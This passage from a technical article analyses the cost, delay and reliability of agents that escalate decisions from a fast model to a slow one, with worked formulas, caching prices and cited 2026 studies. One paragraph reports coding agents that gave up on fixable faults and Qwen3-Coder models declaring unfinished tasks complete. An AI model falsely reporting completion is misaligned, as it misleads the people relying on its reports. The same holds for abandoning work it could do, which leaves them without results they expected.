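The last term is the cost of the remaining cheap steps, which escalation avoids. Suppose the slow model is right 97 per cent of the time, a call costs 5 cents, an error costs $2 and a cheap step costs a tenth of a cent. The threshold is then 0.955 with 20 steps left and 0.945 at the end. The formula treats the cost of a call as fixed, but if the growing record raised it to 15 cents by the end, the final threshold would fall to 0.895. The saved steps and the rising cost of a call both favour escalating early.

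Early signals of failure are poor. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that uncertainty in the middle of web research tasks was only weakly related to whether the agent eventually failed. An agent that follows a bad lead can try another search. Uncertainty may predict failure better in coding, where each command changes files that later steps depend on.

Coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also usually kept working on faults they could not fix, even though they found evidence early on that they were stuck. Adding a tool for passing the task to a person made them stop sooner, but it also led some to give up on faults they could have fixed. The Qwen3-Coder models mostly ignored the tool and tended to declare the task complete instead.

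A program outside the model can detect some of these cases. Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes a feature of LiteLLM, which is software that chooses between language models. The feature moves a task to a stronger model after the current one makes the same tool call with the same inputs three times, or when a call keeps failing. Previously, the router classified each message separately. A user's "can you try a different approach?" looked like a simple request, so the router sent it back to the model that was already failing.

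Elapsed time is an even simpler trigger. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts every task with a small model. If the small model fails or runs out of time, a large model starts the task from scratch. Calculations from recorded runs on 466 software bugs showed that this would cut GPU use by 16.4 per cent without solving fewer bugs. A router that knew each task's difficulty in advance would have saved 17.9 per cent. But anyone whose task times out has to wait for both models, so the method suits work that people hand over and check later.

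A learned rule can time the handover between models better than a fixed step count. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) trained such a rule on complete runs in which another model had marked the steps where a handover made sense. An agent using the rule solved 159 of 274 household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 137 when the handover came at a fixed step, at a similar cost. Handing over slightly before or after the marked steps often worked as well, so the timing has some room for error.

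### Escalating after a failed review

A review can catch failures that the worker's own confidence doesn't reveal. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that relied on reviews. It ran for ten days to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, and a person checked on it once a day. Each piece of work followed this rule:

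1. The cheapest model that could plausibly do the work attempts it.
2. A model one tier up reviews the result.
3. If the work fails, it goes back to the same tier with feedback.
4. If it fails again, it moves up one tier, and eventually to the person.
5. When a stronger model finds a method that works, later jobs of the same kind go to the cheaper tier with that method in their instructions.

The agent reproduced the result. It used 403 sessions of routine workers and 35 of strong ones, and the routine workers accounted for 86 per cent of the spending on workers. That share excludes the most capable model, which ran 211 times to direct the work. The agent passed 25 matters to the person.

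Feedback sometimes made escalation to a strong worker unnecessary. In one case, three routine sessions had failed to speed up the training of a large model, which took 958 seconds per step. The directing model then wrote six possible explanations and gave one routine worker new instructions every half hour. The time per step fell to 180 seconds within a single session.

Written files also preserved information across handovers. The directing model lost its working context 47 times, and each time it resumed from a short file describing the current state. Nijkamp and colleagues call the campaign an existence proof, and they did not compare it with a single strong model or with random escalation. Their rule escalates late by design, sending work to a stronger model only after two failed attempts. That delay is acceptable in a campaign where experiments run for hours and a failed one can run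 again, but it would be too long on a live phone call.

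## Measuring what the arrangement costs and saves

A fast policy with a gate saves money only if the slow calls it avoids would have cost more than the fast policy, the gate and the handovers combined. Many published savings figures omit one of these costs or are based on a comparison with an alternative that few companies would choose.

### Cost and delay per decision

Let c_f be the cost of one decision by the fast policy, c_g the cost of running the gate, c_s the cost of a slow call, and c_h the extra cost of a handover, for example when the slow model has to read a record it hasn't seen before. If e is the escalation rate, the average decision costs

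C = c_f + c_g + e(c_s + c_h)

An agent that sends everything to the slow model pays c_s per decision. The gate is cheaper as long as e stays below the break-even escalation rate:

e* = (c_s − c_f − c_g) / (c_s + c_h)

Suppose a fast decision costs $0.001, a call to the slow model costs $0.05, and the agent escalates 15 per cent of its decisions. If the gate and the handover are free, the average decision costs 0.001 + 0.15 × 0.05 = $0.0085, which is 83 per cent less than using the slow model for every decision. The arrangement would save money at any escalation rate below 98 per cent. If each handover adds $0.05, the average cost rises to $0.016 and the break-even rate falls to 49 per cent.

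The average delay is 0.3 + 0.15 × 8 = 1.5 seconds, but 85 per cent of decisions take 0.3 seconds and the rest take 8.3. The median is therefore 0.3 seconds and the 95th percentile is 8.3, slightly worse than the slow model alone. Cutting the escalation rate from 15 to 6 per cent would nearly halve the average delay but leave the 95th percentile at 8.3 seconds. At 4 per cent, the 95th percentile would drop to 0.3 seconds.

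Real slow models don't always take 8 seconds. If 15 per cent of decisions escalate, the slowest 5 per cent of all decisions are the slowest third of the slow calls. The agent's 95th-percentile response time is then roughly the slow model's 67th, and its 99th is roughly the slow model's 93rd. The slow model's average response time isn't enough to calculate either figure.

If steps are independent, a 20-step task has a 96 per cent chance of at least one slow call (1 − 0.85²⁰). The average task has three slow calls and takes 30 seconds, compared with 160 seconds for the slow model alone. About 7 per cent of tasks need six or more slow calls and take at least 54 seconds. In practice escalations cluster, because an agent that is lost at one step is usually still lost at the next. Clustering means that more tasks finish without any slow call and the slowest ones take longer.

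### Re-reading the record

The handover cost is small if the slow model needs only a short message, but large if it needs the agent's whole record. Providers charge less for text that is still in a model's cache, which holds a processed copy of what the model has just read. Each model has its own cache, so providers may charge full price for the whole record when the agent escalates to the slow model.

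Suppose the record has reached 100,000 tokens, and the slow model charges $5 per million tokens for new text and a tenth of that for cached text. Reading the record costs $0.50 at full price and $0.05 from the cache. If the rest of a slow call still costs $0.05, using the slow model alone with the cache costs $0.10 per decision. The agent with the gate costs 0.001 + 0.15 × (0.05 + 0.50) = $0.0835 per decision if every escalation reads the record at full price. The saving falls from 83 to 17 per cent, and the break-even rate falls from 98 to 18 per cent. These figures exclude the cost of the fast policy's own reading.

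Current prices can wipe out the saving. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs, per million tokens, $5 to write to a five-minute cache, $8 to write to a one-hour cache, $0.20 to read from the cache and $20 for output. For prompts over 100,000 tokens, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.625 to write to the cache, $0.05 to read from it and $2.50 for output. The table assumes a record of 100,000 tokens that grows by 1,000 at each step, with steps a minute apart. It also assumes that Haiku writes 50 tokens per decision and Opus writes 500.

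| Who decides | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| Opus at every step | $0.035 |
| Haiku, 15% escalated, five-minute cache | $0.044 |
| Haiku, 15% escalated, one-hour cache | $0.018 |
| Haiku, 15% escalated, Opus reads only a 2,000-token summary | $0.009 |

With the five-minute cache, 44 per cent of the calls to Opus come after the cache has expired, and each one has to write the whole record again for about 50 cents. As a result, the gate costs a quarter more than using Opus for everything. The one-hour cache costs more to write but cuts the total to about half the cost of using Opus alone. Using a summary costs even less, but in the handover experiments on software bugs it led to fewer solved tasks than starting again.

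Designers of routers have begun to account for this. *SCX Router* (2026) describes one that prices a model's reading of the conversation as

h × cached price + (1 − h) × full price

where h is the probability that the cache is still usable. In the five-minute example h is 0.56, so Opus pays about $2.33 per million tokens on average, nearly 12 times its cached price. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes a platform that tracks how much of the conversation each model still has in its cache, including a model last used several turns ago. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) adds a cost for moving the context, and warns that frequent routing can make an agent oscillate between models.

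The same problem affects agents that use a strong model by default and hand easy steps to a cheaper one. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) shows that such a switch cuts the cost of reading only if the cheap model's full price is below the strong model's cached price. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5's full price is $0.10 and Opus 5.5's cached price is $0.20, so switching to Haiku saves money on reading. Above 100,000 tokens, Haiku's full price rises to $0.50, and the switch costs more than it saves. An agent whose record grows slightly past that limit during a task could therefore start losing money even though its gate has not changed.

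Kumar and Pandey recalculated the cost of 600 published runs by coding agents. About 98.6 per cent of the input tokens would have come from the cache. Charging full price for all input overstated the cost by a factor of 7.1 on average if the cache worked almost perfectly, and by a factor of 1.45 if it was half as effective. They name three routing papers that ignore the discount for cached tokens. One, *AgentRouter*, reports a saving of 71.8 per cent, though on tasks of only 4 to 12 steps, where ignoring the discount causes a smaller error than on long tasks.

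Staying with one model to protect its cache can cost more than switching. *Switchcraft* (2026) compared a router that chose a model afresh at every turn with one that kept the current model whenever it was good enough. The two were about equally accurate, but the second cost 7.3 per cent more, because reading from an expensive model's cache can cost more than reading at a cheap model's full price.

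A cold cache also adds delay. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), caching only the fixed instructions at the start of an agent's prompt cut the time before four models began to answer by 6 to 31 per cent, and their cost by 41 to 81 per cent. A timestamp near the start of the prompt is enough to lose the benefit, because the text no longer matches the cached version.

Cached reading is cheap per token, but agents do a lot of it. When Anthropic halved the price of cached reading for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model became about 20 per cent cheaper for most agent work, according to *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026). Cached reading must therefore have made up about 40 per cent of the typical bill before the cut.

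### Quality-cost curves

A gate with an adjustable threshold has a different cost and success rate at each setting. Plotting success rate against cost for each setting gives a quality-cost curve. The curve runs from the fast policy alone, at the lowest cost, to an agent that escalates everything, which costs slightly more than the slow model alone because the fast policy still runs.

The curve is hard to interpret without a random-escalation baseline. For separate decisions, random escalation gives a straight line between the two ends of the curve, because each extra slow call is equally likely to go to a decision the fast policy would get wrong. The table continues the earlier example of 100 decisions, where the fast policy struggled with 15 and the slow model was right 97 per cent of the time.

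| Share escalated | Random escalation | Gate that finds every hard decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 91.9% | 94.0% |
| 15% | 92.5% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 94.3% | 98.0% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The area between the two curves is the gate's advantage averaged across all escalation rates, here 3.1 percentage points. At the best rate, the advantage is twice that. The average doesn't show this because it gives equal weight to rates that nobody would choose. Two gates whose curves cross can also have the same area. Area is still convenient for ranking many routers with one number. *LatentRouter* (2026) describes MMR-Bench, a benchmark for models that read images, which rescales the area so that different tests are comparable. A company with a fixed budget should compare the curves at that budget.

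In a closed loop, random escalation doesn't follow the straight line. In the ReDAct experiment on household tasks, random escalation made about 15 per cent as many GPT-5.2 calls as running GPT-5.2 alone. The straight line predicts a success rate of about 0.70 at that point, but the agent reached 0.77. A gate that beats the line may still lose to random escalation, so researchers have to run the random version on the same tasks.

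### A benchmark of routers

The largest comparison of this kind, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers single questions rather than agents. It tests six routers using answers from 13 leading models to about 12,400 questions in ten datasets. It compares each router with a random choice of model, with GPT-5 (the most accurate single model), and with an "oracle" that always picks the cheapest model that gets the question right.

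The best routers matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7 per cent lower cost, or beat its accuracy by up to 4 per cent. Others did worse than GPT-5 alone. Two of them, HybridLLM and FrugalGPT, choose between a cheap model and a strong one, as a gate does, and struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7 per cent less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from its own list of models, so the results aren't directly comparable.

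In a second test with 20 small models, the leading routers did little better than a rule that sent each dataset to the model that was best on it. On the questions that three or fewer of the small models could answer, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time. Most of the routers' benefit seems to come from recognising the kind of question, such as mathematics or programming, and not from spotting the hard questions within that kind. Laya's confidence had the same limit in Doom.

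The benchmark also shows that choosing a model on cost and accuracy alone can result in much slower responses. On a test of agents that use tools, two models with similar accuracy and cost took an estimated 262 and 32 seconds to respond. The researchers knew of no router that weighed accuracy, cost and response time together.

### Fast Models, Slow Evidence

The costs evaluators forget are often small, such as the cost of the gate itself. Jiawei Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, initially reported that a decision model could cut the cost of a safety review by 23.9 per cent, but put the saving at 4.3 per cent after recalculating every number from the raw outputs.

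The study covers 11 decisions that an agent's software makes around its main model, such as which tool to call, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, and whether a document contains hidden instructions to the agent. Li built 7,283 test cases from 18 public sources and gave the same inputs to two decision models, Jev and Laya. Jev was more accurate on nine of the 11 decisions, by 10.8 to 46 percentage points, and they tied on the other two.

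One of the ties was on whether a request needed a strong language model or a cheap one could handle it. Half of the requests needed the strong model, but Jev answered "cheap" for 99.5 per cent of all requests and did no better than chance. Laya's scores were no better. Without training on examples, neither could be used to judge a request's difficulty before any model had attempted it. Li cautions that the labels came mostly from single attempts at multiple-choice questions, which a cheap model can get right by luck.

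For the safety review, Li used Jev as a gate in front of a language model that reviewed requests for harmful content. Jev released any request whose probability of harm was below a threshold and sent the rest to the reviewer. The test had 540 requests, 225 of them harmful. Costs are relative to using the reviewer alone.

| Jev's threshold | Requests sent to the reviewer | Harmful requests missed | Total cost |
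|---|---|---|---|
| None (reviewer alone) | 100% | 11.6% | 100.0 |
| 0.05 | 75.2% | 11.6% | 104.7 |
| 0.10 | 65.6% | 11.6% | 95.7 |
| 0.20 | 58.9% | 12.0% | 87.8 |
| 0.30 | 53.3% | 15.1% | 80.9 |

Li's first calculation left out the cost of running Jev, which was about a fifth of the reviewer's bill. At a threshold of 0.10, that cost used up most of the saving. At the stricter threshold of 0.05, using the gate cost 4.7 per cent more than having no gate.

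The break-even formula would not have predicted this loss. If the gate costs a fifth as much as a slow call, the break-even escalation rate is about 80 per cent, so escalating 75.2 per cent of requests should save a little. But the requests that Jev released were cheaper to review than average. At the 0.10 threshold, the reviewer handled 34.4 per cent fewer requests, yet its bill fell by only 23.9 per cent. The cost of a slow call in the formula must therefore be the average over the decisions that escalate, which in an agent are often those with the longest records.

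The reviewer was also unusually cheap, at $72 per million requests. If it had cost ten times as much, Jev would have accounted for about 2 per cent of the bill, and the same gate would have saved about 22 per cent. A gate can save little when the slow model costs only five times as much as the fast one.

Li considers speed the more lasting benefit, since Jev released 34 to 41 per cent of requests in about 0.3 seconds at the middle settings. The reviewer handled requests in batches of six, which took a median of 4.1 seconds and 33.8 seconds at the 95th percentile. The slowest cases hardly improved because most requests were still escalated to the reviewer. At 65.6 per cent escalated, the combined system's 95th-percentile time is roughly the reviewer's 92nd.

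Li also made an error at first that Bailo had made in the Doom test, choosing each threshold on the data used to test it. The gates were meant to miss at most 5 per cent of the cases that needed the slow path. When Li corrected the error with 500 random splits, the gates exceeded that limit in about half of them. In the worst twentieth of the splits, the miss rate was 6 to 8 per cent for the decision with 800 relevant cases, and 10 to 17 per cent for decisions with 100 to 200. In the safety review, Jev's screening caused at least one extra miss in 47 per cent of splits.

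Li's mistakes didn't all make the gates look better than they were. The first version put the quality of a gate for retrieved documents at 45 to 58 per cent, but that was the accuracy of the gate's own judgments. When such a gate passes an irrelevant document, the result is an extra call to the language model, which costs money but does little harm. At the 5 per cent setting, the language model would still have received 97.9 per cent of the questions it could answer, but Jev avoided only a fifth of the calls. A perfect gate could have avoided at most 58 per cent, because the rest of the documents were relevant.

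One person ran these tests on two models that had not been trained on the tasks. For the safety review, language models supplied the labels treated as correct, which matched the original datasets' labels only 72.8 per cent of the time. The saving would therefore change with a different review policy, but the missing cost and the reused data are errors whichever labels are right.

### Cost per completed task

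According to CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that buyers should look at price per completed task instead of price per token. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because Astra is expensive per token, but the argument applies equally to a cheap fast policy.

Unlike cost per decision, cost per completed task (total spending divided by successes) accounts for a weaker agent's failures and extra steps. Suppose the slow model alone finishes a task in 20 steps at $0.05 each and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An agent with a gate costs $0.0085 per step, but takes 35 steps and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Each completed task costs $0.37 with the gate and $1.11 with the slow model alone, so the gate saves about two thirds per completed task, compared with 83 per cent per step. If a person has to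 finish every failed task, the gate is cheaper overall only if that work costs less than about $7 per task.

An agent's cost grows faster than its number of steps, because each step reads everything before it. In Kumar and Pandey's 600 runs, doubling the number of steps multiplied the cost by about 2.3. The number of steps explained 84 per cent of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average length of the tools' output explained 4 per cent. Some link between steps and cost is inevitable, since cost is a sum over steps, but a designer who compares two fast policies by price per call could easily pick the one that costs more per task because it takes more steps.

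### Large savings in the field

Companies and researchers often report much larger savings than Li found. Some of these come from sources other than a gate.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) implies a saving of 93 per cent on a benchmark of banking tasks. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success rates on tasks kept aside for testing, which avoids the mistake Li made with thresholds. But the 93 per cent figure doesn't isolate what escalation saved, because better instructions can raise a cheap model's success rate without any gate. The costs also exclude developer time, and the method needs a way to tell which runs succeeded. A benchmark provides that, but the online shop may learn about a wrong refund weeks later or never.

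Developer time can outweigh the other costs at a small scale. Two weeks of an engineer's time on a gate costs $8,000 at $100 an hour. The gate in the first worked example saves 4.15 cents per decision, so it would recover that cost after about 190,000 decisions. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would take more than six months to make that many, and prices will probably have changed by then.

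Mane reports that splitting judgment from labour made a production assistant cheaper to run, but does not give total costs before and after the change. In Mane's personal setup, a local model handles most of the tokens, while paid models account for most of the spending. Mane's cost per token for the local model covers electricity but not the machine. The same model on the same machine also ran about ten times faster with some software than with others, so anyone copying the setup would need to measure throughput before estimating a saving.

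Airbnb saves money by replacing the large model outright, with no slow backup. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha trained a small language model to screen content for breaches of the company's rules on pricing and payment. It matched leading models on 10,000 test examples, with response times under 100 milliseconds and at about 1 per cent of the cost. This is evidence that a company with plenty of examples of one narrow decision may not need a gate for it.

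Uber cut its cost per AI request by 34 per cent and its cost per session by 52 per cent, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. This implies about 27 per cent fewer requests per session (0.48 / 0.66 = 0.73), so the saving came from fewer requests as well as cheaper ones. Uber moved some work to cheaper openly available models and regularly tested which model suited which job, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving came from routing. Neither figure measures whether sessions were as successful as before.

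A saving can also look large because the method used for comparison is expensive. *ODAR* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a question's difficulty and then uses a fast model alone, adds one slow check, or adds five slow answers. The paper reports costs 1.78 times lower than self-consistency, a method that asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. By its figures, 35 per cent of questions get one slow call and 24 per cent get five, an average of 1.55 per question. Calling the slow model once for every question would take a third fewer slow calls. ODAR's accuracy may justify its cost, but the system doesn't save money compared with that simpler design, which most companies would start from.

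### A protocol for testing a gate

A company can find out whether its own gate pays with the following test.

1. Collect complete tasks and divide them into two sets, one for choosing thresholds and one for testing. Divide by task and not by step, because steps from the same task resemble each other.
2. Choose the threshold on the first set, with a margin for error, and don't adjust it after seeing the second.
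3. Run four agents on the test tasks in a closed loop: the fast policy alone, the slow model alone with caching switched on, the gate, and random escalation at the gate's rate.
4. Count all spending, including the gate, cache writes, retries and any review, and divide by completed tasks. Report the failures as well, with what each kind costs to put right.
5. Record the median, 95th and 99th percentile delays for single decisions and for whole tasks, from where the customers are. Li measured Jev's median at 325 milliseconds from one site and 83 from another.
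6. After launch, audit a random sample of the decisions that the gate did not escalate.

The margin in step 2 depends on how many cases the company has that should escalate. Suppose the gate should miss no more than 5 per cent of them. With 200 such cases, a threshold that misses 10 has about an even chance of missing more than 5 per cent of new ones. To be 95 per cent sure of meeting the target, the company should pick a threshold that misses no more than 4 of the 200. With 800 cases it can allow 29. Collecting more cases therefore saves money later, because the company can use a looser threshold that escalates fewer decisions. A gate also changes which cases the agent sees, as ReDAct showed when it made fewer calls than planned, so the company has to check the escalation rate again with both models running.

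The closed-loop test in step 3 needs more tasks than most published experiments use. A company would need about 1,600 tasks per agent to distinguish an 81 per cent success rate from a 77 per cent one, or somewhat fewer if all the agents attempt the same tasks. If it can't run that many, it should treat a gap of a few points between the gate and random escalation as unproven.

The audit in step 6 checks for confident mistakes that the gate lets through. If 1 per cent of accepted decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For n decisions with no errors, this upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 decisions. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and three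 errors raise it to about 2.6 per cent.

Even a 1 per cent error rate can be too high, because an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and escalates 15 per cent of them accepts the other 8,500 from the fast policy. A sample with no errors is therefore still compatible with 85 errors a day. Decisions that move money need a separate sample, because a sample of all decisions may contain only a few of them. The auditor also has to be more reliable than the fast policy. The slow model can check 300 decisions for $15 at the price in the worked example, but it may make the same mistakes as the fast policy, so people should check at least part of the sample.

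An audit with good results covers only the period it examined. To catch later decline, Mane tracks tokens, cost and the share of output that reviewers accept without changes, separately for each model. A falling acceptance rate can reveal that an updated model has become slightly worse.
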